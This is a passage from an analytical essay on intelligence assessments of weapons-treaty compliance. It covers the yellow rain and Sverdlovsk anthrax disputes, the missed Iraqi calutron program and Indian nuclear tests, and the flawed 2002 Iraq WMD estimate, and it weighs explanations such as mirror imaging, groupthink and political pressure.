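Meselson answers the question about rebel villages by arguing that reports would appear wherever American officials came looking for them. People under bombardment also have more reason than others to think that a strange substance from the sky is a weapon. Meselson and his colleagues were parties to this dispute, and most of the detailed case against the charge comes from them, but it relies heavily on work by government laboratories and declassified telegrams from the government's own team. If the weapon was an unknown incapacitating agent, Haig accused the right governments but was still wrong about the poison, since he named fungal toxins. Despite his doubts, Tucker puts the burden of proof on those who say that secret evidence supports the toxin charge.

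The United States has never withdrawn the yellow rain accusation. Gary Crocker, the State Department analyst who led much of the investigation, still defended it in a 2012 interview for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, introduced by Zadrozny. He argued that victims in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan could not have coordinated their stories, and that testimony, samples and secret intelligence showed the same toxins in all three countries. But Robert Gates had conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan was false, which weakens Crocker's argument considerably.

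### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city about 900 miles east of Moscow. The first press reports, in a Russian émigré publication in West Germany, described an explosion at a military installation and about a thousand deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American suspicion grew. In October 1979 CIA analysts considered an accident with a biological weapon only one possible explanation. They and their colleagues then reexamined satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site. By 1980 they called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling."

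Moscow said in March 1980 that people had caught anthrax by eating meat from infected animals. American analysts rejected this as the main cause, but they believed that inhaled anthrax kills soon after exposure, and people had kept dying for nearly two months. They concluded that the first victims had breathed in spores from the laboratory and later ones had eaten contaminated beef.

The CIA asked Meselson to review the evidence in 1980. The reports were mostly secondhand accounts from Soviet doctors, and he doubted the sources because the reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time also said he had seen nothing unusual.

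Meselson kept asking Soviet officials for more information, and in 1986 he met four of the physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them and a colleague toured the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. The region had a long history of anthrax in livestock, and 27 people in another Soviet city had died in 1927, probably after eating infected sausage. An editorial in the same issue described the evidence for both American charges, yellow rain and Sverdlovsk, as "largely discredited." Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, though he still wanted a thorough investigation.

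### The map and the wind

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team there in June 1992 and again in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how they reconstructed the outbreak even though the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They obtained a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and the families and friends of the dead about where each patient had lived and worked.

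They compiled data on 77 patients and knew both the home and the workplace of 66. They mapped where those 66 had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and 57 were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, for a total of 60 out of 66.

The date came from five men who lived and worked outside the area but had attended military reserve classes at a neighboring army base. The classes began on Monday, April 2. Weather records from an airport ten kilometers away showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but not again before the first patients fell ill, and seldom during the rest of the month. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound.

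Contaminated meat could in principle have killed the same number of people, but it would not explain why the victims were in a line downwind of a laboratory. Inhaled spores could also explain the later deaths. The longest incubation period among the fatal cases was 43 days, and earlier experiments on monkeys had shown that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. Russian pathologists had also preserved tissue showing that the victims had inhaled anthrax. The American analysts had been right about the leak but wrong to think that contaminated meat was needed to explain how long the outbreak lasted.

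The map confirmed the leak but could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty permits. American specialists insisted that the release was far larger, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had put it at up to 10 kilograms. The case for a treaty violation therefore also needed evidence about the work at Compound 19. That evidence came from Yeltsin's admissions and from defectors who described a vast Soviet weapons program.

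### What separated the two cases

The decisive test in both disputes was to check what each explanation implied about physical evidence, such as the pollen in a spot or the location of a victim. Meselson did this with the yellow spots in 1983, but he couldn't do it for Sverdlovsk until 1992, because the wind records in an American archive were of little use without the victims' addresses. For yellow rain, the American government already had the samples and needed only a microscope to examine them.

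In 1988 Meselson relied on autopsy photographs that Soviet officials had chosen to show, much as the officials he had criticized had relied on refugees selected by Hmong interpreters. The photographs may have been genuine, since inhaled anthrax can spread through the body. But he mistook an account that fitted the available evidence for one that had survived a real test. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the yellow rain charge probably reinforced his doubts about Sverdlovsk. Some loss of trust in the agencies was reasonable, but the satellite images and intercepts from Sverdlovsk did not depend on Hmong refugees or the Minnesota laboratory. An analyst who rejects a second accusation because the first was false risks a form of confirmation bias.

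Outside review also worked much better for yellow rain than for Sverdlovsk. The government charged the Soviets with toxin warfare without asking the National Academy of Sciences or the president's science adviser to evaluate the evidence. When Meselson and a colleague assembled 35 government and university experts in April 1983, a botanist suggested calling Seeley, who recognized the droppings the same day. In 1988 the Soviet physicians presented the false explanation of Sverdlovsk to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists, including an audience at the National Academy, and it survived. Unlike the 1983 reviewers, these listeners had no samples to examine, only a presentation.

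Two cases are too few to show how often such accusations are false, and these two differed in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most. They also do not show that scientists judge compliance better than intelligence analysts, since each group was right once. The cases are also unusual in how much evidence eventually came out. If the Soviet Union had survived, Sverdlovsk might still look like a false accusation.

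Drawing on the yellow rain case, Tucker would accept a preponderance of evidence for voicing concern or requesting an inspection, but would want something close to criminal proof before other governments impose sanctions. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told him that waiting for certainty would have put thousands of lives at risk in Southeast Asia. That is a good argument for raising the alarm early, but it doesn't show that Haig could not have waited for a second laboratory's results.

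The Clinton administration repeated the mistake with higher stakes in August 1998, when it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after a single soil sample from nearby tested positive for an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. According to Tucker, no independent laboratory had confirmed the result, and nobody had collected control samples to rule out other explanations, such as pesticide residue.

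## Nuclear programs that analysts missed in Iraq and India

In Iraq and India, Western analysts made the opposite mistake to Haig's and missed nuclear work that was under way. Iraq's secret uranium enrichment came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. Analysts learned of India's preparations for its May 1998 nuclear tests when the bombs went off. In both cases, people who later examined the failure thought analysts had dismissed a choice the country might make because it made little sense to them.

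### Iraq's calutrons

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and bomb makers usually want uranium enriched to about 90 percent. In electromagnetic separation, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions curve more tightly than the heavier uranium-238 ions, so the two land in different collectors. Calutrons process uranium in batches and use enormous amounts of electricity. The United States built them for its first atomic bombs but abandoned them for a cheaper method.

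Iraq took up electromagnetic separation in 1982, a year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iraqi evaluation finished in 1981 had already concluded that this method suited the country best. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the later inspectors, explains why. Iraq had cheap electricity and hydroelectric dams that stood idle much of the time, the Americans had published much of their wartime data, and no export controls covered the parts. Iraqi engineers also added microprocessors and fiber optics, which made the machines more reliable than the American originals.

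Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found little when they first arrived in May 1991. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes how the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings at the main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, and scattered debris to hide traces of their work. Iraq claimed to have made transformers at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but the inspectors noticed that the site's power supply was much larger than transformer production would require. Then a defector described a huge electromagnetic project, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. On June 28 a team arrived unannounced at a military camp. While guards held them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove around the camp and photographed nearly a hundred trucks loaded with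 calutron magnets and other equipment. Iraq declared the program nine days later.

American aircraft had already bombed Tarmiya without knowing what it was. Analysts had marked it as a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and a plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. The Americans realized how important the site was only when hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment.

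### What inspectors saw before the war

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from making nuclear weapons and required it to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but Thorne estimates that the facilities they checked covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq developed its calutrons in other buildings there. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had never done so in any country, and Davis and Kay found no record of a government asking for one in Iraq. The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, says the agency consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary."

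Clean inspections of the declared facilities therefore gave almost no evidence about whether Iraq had calutrons nearby. Iraq even produced about three grams of plutonium in secret at a declared reactor.

### How far Iraq was from a bomb

Americans were aware of the danger before the war. In November 1990, the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* reported general agreement that Iraq could develop a sizeable nuclear capability within a decade, and also discussed what would follow if Iraq built a weapon within months. These were views current in Washington, not a formal intelligence estimate. A dissenting report from ISRI questions whether the calutrons surprised Western governments, given how the Bush administration had talked about Iraq before the war. But general warnings about an Iraqi bomb don't show that officials knew how Iraq planned to make one. Most experts expected centrifuges,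 according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq was working on those too, but gave them lower priority.

The inspectors Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb. The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 calutrons, which at full performance could have supplied one or two bombs a year. Only eight were running when the war began. Iraq had been installing about one a month, and at that pace the other 62 would have taken five more years. One of the eight reached about two-thirds of its intended beam current and ran 15 to 25 percent of the time instead of 55 percent, which implies roughly a quarter of its intended output. Davis and Kay's estimate therefore seems to assume that Iraq would have sped up considerably, and they conceded that they did not know whether Iraq could have made the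 whole plant work as designed.

Iraq declared that it had produced very little enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* lists 640 grams enriched to an average of 7.2 percent at Tuwaitha and 685 grams enriched to 3 percent at Tarmiya. Iraq also had no practical bomb design, if its account to the inspectors was accurate.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, has reconstructed Iraq's nuclear program from Iraqi sources. A passage from her book, reprinted in The Page 99 Test's *Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer's Unclear Physics* (2016), describes a nervous progress report by Jafar, the scientist in charge, in April 1987. The program could not meet the deadline promised to Saddam Hussein two years earlier. Pilot trials of the calutrons were still unreliable, and the program had neglected other enrichment methods in favor of them. In *Revisiting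 Osirak* (2011), she nevertheless concludes that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability despite "gross inefficiencies." In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

If she is right, "within a decade" was a reasonable forecast, even though the forecasters did not know about Iraq's largest enrichment program. But the forecast was little help in choosing which buildings to bomb or inspect.

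After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to make a bomb sooner, using highly enriched uranium that was already under IAEA safeguards. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* says this emerged only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in August 1995, when inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years. Such surprises later made analysts slow to believe Iraqi denials that were true.

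### Concealment and collection in Iraq

Iraq hid the program well. It ordered the iron cores for the magnets from Europe in the name of its State Electric Establishment. The cores were ordered in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraq finished them at home. The army had closed off the whole area around Tarmiya, so the site had no air defenses or rows of fences to attract a photo analyst's attention, and its electricity came in through an underground cable.

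Foreign agencies also didn't look hard enough. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says the agencies had always assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal such a large, power-hungry project early. Davis and Kay leave open whether Iraq's bulk purchases of ordinary parts should have alerted the agencies. They add that the U.S. tilt toward Iraq during its war with Iran may have made things easier for Iraq. But whatever its government's politics, an agency that wasn't looking for calutrons had little reason to count orders for iron.

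### India's tests

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and described it as peaceful. It announced three more explosions on May 11, 1998, and two on May 13, and Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. "We did not get it right," the CIA's director, Tenet (1998), said in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*. India had signed neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and reporters at the United Nations' *India Press Conference* (1998) that June were still asking whether it would consider joining them. The tests therefore broke neither treaty, and American intelligence failed to detect and warn of them rather than misjudging their legality.

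The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had taken office in March, having stopped just short of promising a nuclear test. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, quotes its manifesto's commitment to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons," meaning to add them to India's arsenal. He notes that all the major parties wanted to keep a nuclear option and that the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, was considered a moderate in the BJP.

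Vajpayee's record was a stronger warning than the manifesto. Burr (2013), who edited a collection of declassified American documents on India, recounts that Vajpayee authorized test preparations in 1996, when his government lasted less than two weeks. That August he asked the American ambassador, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy told Washington that he and his party would favor a test and that American arguments would not dissuade them.

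In April 1998, Indian leaders assured American officials that they would do nothing hasty and would first review the country's security policy. Few people in the Indian government knew about the planned nuclear tests, so some of those who gave assurances may have believed them. A CIA paper of April 13, described in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent.

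India had also learned to hide its test preparations. In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert. An American official described the pictures as "clear as mud," but the ambassador showed one to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned against a test. The New York Times soon published the story. India did not test that winter, but it now knew more about what American satellites could see, and in 1998 it concealed its preparations far better. A government that uses its intelligence to confront another state may prevent one violation but make the next one harder to detect.

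### Admiral Jeremiah's findings

Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is secret, but he summarized it at a press conference on June 2, 1998, and the CIA (1998) published a transcript. He warned that he could not discuss many of his recommendations because of secrecy, so the public list would be unbalanced.

Jeremiah said that intelligence analysts and policymakers had both assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave." They expected it to moderate its campaign promises once in office, as Western politicians often do, and did not see why India would give up economic benefits to conduct a test. He wanted the agencies to consult outside experts and have someone argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence.

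He attributed the surprise to American failure and Indian success in "about equal" measure. One analyst was regularly assigned to the task. The agencies collected far more pictures than they could examine, and he said much of the material ended up "on the cutting room floor." Burr writes that satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analyzed them in time.

After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts review the evidence for about five days, and they found signs that something might have been happening. But similar activity had gone on at the site since the early 1990s without a test, so the signs were much weaker evidence than they seemed in hindsight. Jeremiah also denied that analysts had ignored very strong indications, since India's public statements suggested that it would not test. He thought a warning would not have enabled Washington to stop the tests.

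Coverage had also been thin in 1974, when the United States failed to foresee India's nuclear test. Richelson finds the official explanations for the two failures "strikingly similar." Reviewers in 1974 blamed the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies. A January 1975 memorandum passed on their recommendation that photo interpreters make sure to examine the images analysts had requested.

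### Does mirror imaging explain the misses?

Mirror imaging explains a surprise only if analysts were doing it beforehand and it affected their conclusion. After a surprise, it is easy to diagnose mirror imaging without showing either.

In January 1996, Steven Ghitelman of the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that India's prime minister, Narasimha Rao, was unlikely to test, partly because Rao wanted to avoid sanctions and continue opening the economy. Ghitelman wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorizing it. He was right, but if Rao had tested, a review might well have accused Ghitelman of assuming that Indians weigh costs as Americans do. His argument relied on knowledge of Rao, but an outsider who saw only his conclusion could not have told whether it was based on that knowledge or on that assumption.

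Best argues that mindset is a general cause of such failures and lists earlier surprises, including Pearl Harbor, the Soviet missiles in Cuba and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In each case, analysts were surprised partly because they failed to imagine that a hostile state would do something apparently irrational. The list includes only failures, and a fair test would also count the leaders who considered a rash act but held back because of the likely consequences, as Rao did.

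Analysts in 1998 had reasons to doubt that India would test a nuclear weapon. These reasons were mistaken, but they were based on India's history, laboratories and politics and did not depend on projecting American values. India had approached a test several times and pulled back, which Richelson thinks may have helped convince analysts that it would pull back again. Specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had a low opinion of Indian technology and thought that a failed test might set the program back. One scholar of India predicted that the BJP would avoid going openly nuclear, partly because it had a coalition to preserve.

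Jeremiah's diagnosis is still partly convincing. He pointed out that Vajpayee's previous government had fallen after 13 days and that Vajpayee now led a coalition of 14 parties. Vajpayee therefore had good reason to test at once, before he lost power again. An analyst could have seen this without any secret source by asking what Vajpayee would lose by waiting, and the embassy's 1996 report would have supported it. But Jeremiah reached his conclusion mostly from classified papers, and the public description of the April CIA paper gives the analysts' judgment but not their reasoning. Mirror imaging probably contributed to the low priority given to Pokhran, but nobody outside the agencies can say how much.

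The diagnosis fits Iraq less well. Americans had built calutrons, so an analyst might have thought of them by asking what American scientists would do with spare electricity, a large budget and no legal access to centrifuge technology. Davis and Kay call the oversight "a major prewar intelligence error" that independent experts shared, and they blame it partly on a failure to consider how modern electronics could improve an old machine. That was an engineering mistake. The analysts may have engaged in a kind of mirror imaging by assuming that Iraq had the same options as a rich country, but an electrical engineer could have corrected that assumption more easily than an expert on Saddam.

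Overconfidence about detection could have misled analysts in both cases, whatever they thought of the leaders. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that India is about to test a nuclear weapon, and believe they would notice the preparations nine times out of ten. If they see nothing, they should lower their estimate to 4 percent, assuming no false alarms. But if they would really notice only three times in ten, they should lower it only to 23 percent, which is high enough to justify asking for more pictures.

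*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments, reports that in 1969 British intelligence expected to give at least six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test. The British added that India could carry out a simple demonstration at short notice and probably conceal the preparations for some time. India did so in May 1974, and the British gave no warning.

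## Iraq's weapons in 2002 and the dispute over political pressure

In September 2002, while Congress was debating a war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The agencies had never written one on that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. They finished it on October 1. Since 1991, UN resolutions had required Iraq to give up all such weapons and missiles with a range over 150 kilometers, so the estimate was in effect a judgment about whether Iraq was complying. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and most of the estimate's main accusations turned out to be false.

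### The estimate and the search

At first, military and CIA teams looked for the weapons separately. According to a CIA history, the government replaced these searches in May 2003 with a single Iraq Survey Group. The CIA's director chose David Kay, one of the inspectors who had uncovered Iraq's calutrons in 1991, as his special adviser on the search. The group issued its main findings in September 2004. The table compares them with the claims in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The findings come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

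| Weapons | Estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq has them, probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, much of it added in the past year | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and no credible evidence shows that it resumed the program |
| Biological | Iraq has them, and most parts of the program are larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War | Iraq probably destroyed its remaining agent in 1991 and 1992, and no evidence shows weapons work after 1996 |
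| Nuclear | Iraq has no weapon, but most agencies think it is rebuilding its program and is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Iraq ended its program in 1991, and no evidence shows an attempt to restart it |
| Missiles | Iraq is deploying missiles that exceed the range limit and is hiding up to a few dozen Scuds | Iraq's missiles exceeded the limit, but it had destroyed its Scuds in 1991 |

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had equally high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programs, and admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of those programs. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. The Air Force disagreed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals.

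Iraq was not fully complying, however. Its missiles exceeded the range limit, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once UN sanctions ended. Troops also found degraded chemical munitions from before 1991, including about 500 between the end of the group's work and April 2006. But the group judged that Iraq had lost or abandoned most of these munitions during its war with Iran in the 1980s, so they were not evidence of the growing arsenal that the estimate described.

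### From missing records to hidden weapons

The CIA tried to explain its mistake in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret review that it later released (National Security Archive, 2012). The review begins with the inspections of 1991, which Iraqi leaders had expected to last a few weeks and reveal little. The inspectors' persistence shocked them. In July 1991 Saddam ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. The Iraqis also destroyed the records, so they could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

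When Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, the Iraqis feared that he would reveal what they were still hiding. They planted a mass of documents on his chicken farm to make him look responsible, then released them. The CIA now considers this a genuine attempt to come clean, apart from the face-saving. At the time, UN inspectors and American analysts took it as more proof that Iraq had been lying, and the inspections became more intrusive. Iraqi leaders concluded that no disclosure would get the sanctions lifted, and eventually stopped cooperating. The inspectors left in December 1998.

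The SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the CIA reviewers, who wrote that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed, and that its statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate." According to excerpts in Time, this was hard to see because Iraq had repeatedly cheated until inspectors caught it and then made concessions, and once analysts know that a government deceives well, that knowledge strongly influences everything they conclude about it.

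American analysts were right that Iraq was hiding something about its Scud missiles, but they mistook an effort to protect a fuel plant for evidence of hidden missiles. Iraq had made its own Scud fuel and feared that the UN would demolish the plant if it found out, so it concealed the records of the fuel it had destroyed. UN inspectors therefore could not account for the fuel, and the analysts took this as a sign that Iraq still had missiles that could use it.

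The claim about new chemical weapons rested on a longer chain of inferences. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had used a particular type of tanker truck to move chemical munitions. Analysts saw such trucks in satellite images of several depots and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions again. Because it seemed to be moving large quantities, they inferred that it had restarted production, and then that it had added much of its stockpile within the past year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "layering" and complained that the estimate contained no warning that the later conclusions would probably not hold if the one about the trucks was wrong. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group learned that the depots had used these trucks to carry water.

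Iraq's attempts to comply could look like cheating. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN an intercepted conversation as proof of Iraqi obstruction. In it, one Iraqi officer told another to "remove" any mention of nerve agents. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later Pentagon study that called Powell's reading wrong and cited the episode as a case in which Iraqi cooperation backfired because of Saddam's record.

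Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and their failure to find weapons should have lowered the agencies' estimates at least somewhat, but in most cases the agencies did not change their judgments. When the Senate committee asked how they had assessed the inspectors' results, no agency could supply anything on the biological inspections, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau had written about the chemical ones. It had pointed out that a supposed decontamination vehicle was a water truck. The committee found that analysts attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at deception, although they had no clear evidence of a large deception effort.

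Investigators still disagree about why Saddam behaved as he did. The Iraq Survey Group thought he was bluffing because he wanted Iran to believe he might have the weapons. A former senior CIA officer gave a similar account on CBS News in 2023, adding that Saddam expected the CIA to see through the bluff. But *Misreading Intentions* found no evidence of a concerted effort to keep up such an illusion. It argues that analysts concentrated on the hunt for weapons and didn't ask what else "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, such as its security and its reputation. Under either explanation, Iraq was being secretive, but analysts misjudged why.

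### Three inquiries

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the agencies had overstated most of the major key judgments or lacked the intelligence to support them. It blamed poor analytic methods, including layering, and a collective presumption that it called groupthink. Its staff had tried to ignore what investigators found in Iraq until they finished reading the prewar intelligence, so that hindsight would not bias their review. The White House refused to let the committee read the president's daily intelligence briefs.

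A British committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported the same month. It found no deliberate distortion, but thought the government's public dossier of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. It also suspected that British analysts had overreacted to having underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991 by leaning toward the worst case.

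Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led the third inquiry, the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed. It reported in March 2005. Its members were allowed to see the daily briefs on Iraqi weapons and described them as "more alarmist, and less nuanced" than the estimate. They told Bush that the agencies had believed what they reported and "were simply wrong." They also dismissed the idea that sharp questions from policymakers amount to politicization, though they acknowledged that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage skepticism.

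The commission had the best access of the three to what the president read, but it had no authority to investigate how he and his officials used it. The Senate committee left that subject for a second phase, which it completed only in 2008. In that phase, the committee compared officials' speeches with hundreds of intelligence documents, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. Officials' statements about chemical and biological weapons mostly matched the intelligence but left out much of its uncertainty.

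The agencies had left out some of that uncertainty themselves. Three days after they finished the secret estimate, the CIA's director released a public version whose key judgments were almost identical, according to the Senate committee's chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. But where the agencies had written "we judge that Iraq has continued" its programs, the public version left out "we judge that," which made a judgment read as a fact.

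### Groupthink or a reasonable mistake

The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularized the term groupthink, studied small groups of advisers under stress. E-International Relations lists the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba among the failures his theory has helped to explain. Robert Jervis, who reviewed all three inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), objected that the theory does not fit Iraq. The estimate came from large, rival agencies whose analysts mostly did not sit in a room together, and several of them dissented in writing.

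Jervis is more persuasive than the Senate committee on whether groupthink was to blame. To show groupthink, the committee needed evidence that people doubted the consensus but kept quiet to preserve it. The best-documented doubters did speak up. Some CIA officers warned about the main source on Iraq's mobile germ factories, who had invented his story, but their warnings were not passed on to analysts at other agencies. An assumption can also persist in an organization without any pressure to agree, if everyone has the same good reasons for holding it.

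Analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a huge nuclear program from inspectors, and had endured years of sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he was disarmed. Jervis thinks that better analysts would still have considered active weapons programs the most likely explanation, but would have been much less certain. An internal review for the CIA supports this view, finding that the analysis relied heavily on information acquired before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions.

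A less confident estimate could have mattered a great deal. A government that considers an unnecessary war four times as bad as a missed violation would need to be at least 80 percent sure of a violation before going to war. An estimate of 95 percent would meet that threshold, while one of 70 percent would favor giving the inspectors more time. Jervis doubts that a more cautious estimate would have changed Bush's mind, but other governments and members of Congress were also deciding what to do.

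### Did officials bend the analysis?

None of the inquiries found an analyst whom officials had ordered to change a judgment about Iraq's weapons. Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East in 2002, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that direct orders were the wrong thing to look for, because analysts knew which answers the administration wanted. He said drafts that supported the case for war passed review easily, while drafts that undermined it drew more questions. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders who have publicly committed to a disputed policy need intelligence to help sell it, so they push the agencies toward unwarranted certainty.

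The CIA's own review of its chemical weapons judgments describes one way political pressure could affect analysts' conclusions even if no analyst gave in to it. Intense interest in Iraqi weapons lowered the threshold for passing on reports about them, so more reports came in from less credible sources. An honest analyst would then have seen more evidence and become more confident.

Investigators can learn about orders and threats from interviews much more easily than they can learn that analysts adjusted their work to avoid pressure they expected. People remember orders and threats, but an analyst who softened a doubt to avoid another round of questions may not think of this as giving in to pressure, and one who does would have to confess to professional misconduct to say so. The claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa illustrates the problem. In October 2002, after its director had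 advised removing the claim from a speech, the CIA told the White House that the evidence was weak. In January 2003 the head of the CIA's weapons center discussed a similar line in the president's State of the Union address with a White House official, and raised no concern about whether it was true. The Senate committee's staff interviewed both men and established what they had said, but an interview can't easily show whether the CIA official kept quiet because of pressure, carelessness or a change of mind.

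Comparisons give better evidence of whether political pressure determined the analysis. Jervis notes that foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed Iraq had some of these weapons. He adds that CIA analysts remained skeptical of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although the administration pressed at least as hard for evidence of one as it did for evidence of weapons. The agencies also weakened their judgment about the drones. In October 2002 they wrote that Iraq "probably intended" them for biological attack, but in an estimate published in January 2003, two months before the invasion, they wrote only that Iraq "may be" modifying them for such use. If pressure had determined the analysis, that judgment should have become more confident as the war approached.

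Rovner's strongest evidence for political pressure is the timing. The agencies' judgments became more alarming and more certain in 2002, when the administration was making its case for war, although the agencies had received little reliable new information. Pressure cannot explain most of the belief that Iraq had weapons, because that belief was older than the pressure and extended well beyond Washington. But the pressure probably helps explain why the agencies sounded so sure and why nobody reopened the question when inspectors found nothing.

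Whether the estimate led to the war is a separate question. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a scholar's blog post critical of Jervis, points out that the administration began its public campaign before the agencies wrote the estimate, and that neither Bush nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time. The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* calls "dead-on" two other joint assessments, in which the agencies forecast what would follow Saddam's fall. But the CIA's internal reviewers concluded that its postwar projections had "little or no impact on policy deliberations," according to the National Security Archive's *White House Ignored CIA Warnings on Iraq* (2005). An administration that disregards unwelcome forecasts and publicizes welcome ones has less need to pressure analysts to change them.

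### Pressure to excuse violations

Governments can also have reasons to play down a violation, such as protecting a treaty or a trade relationship. In April 1998, President Bill Clinton complained that laws imposing automatic sanctions on other countries put enormous pressure on officials to "fudge" the facts, since an honest finding would force them to punish a country they wanted to work with.

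Republicans in Congress made this charge over the INF Treaty. The Obama administration announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a banned cruise missile. Press reports dated the first tests to 2008, so critics suspected that officials had held back the accusation while they negotiated New START and sought the Senate's approval for it in 2010. But the evidence may have taken years to become clear. In 2018 the director of national intelligence said that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over shorter ones from a mobile launcher. The treaty could allow either kind of test by itself, so analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile.

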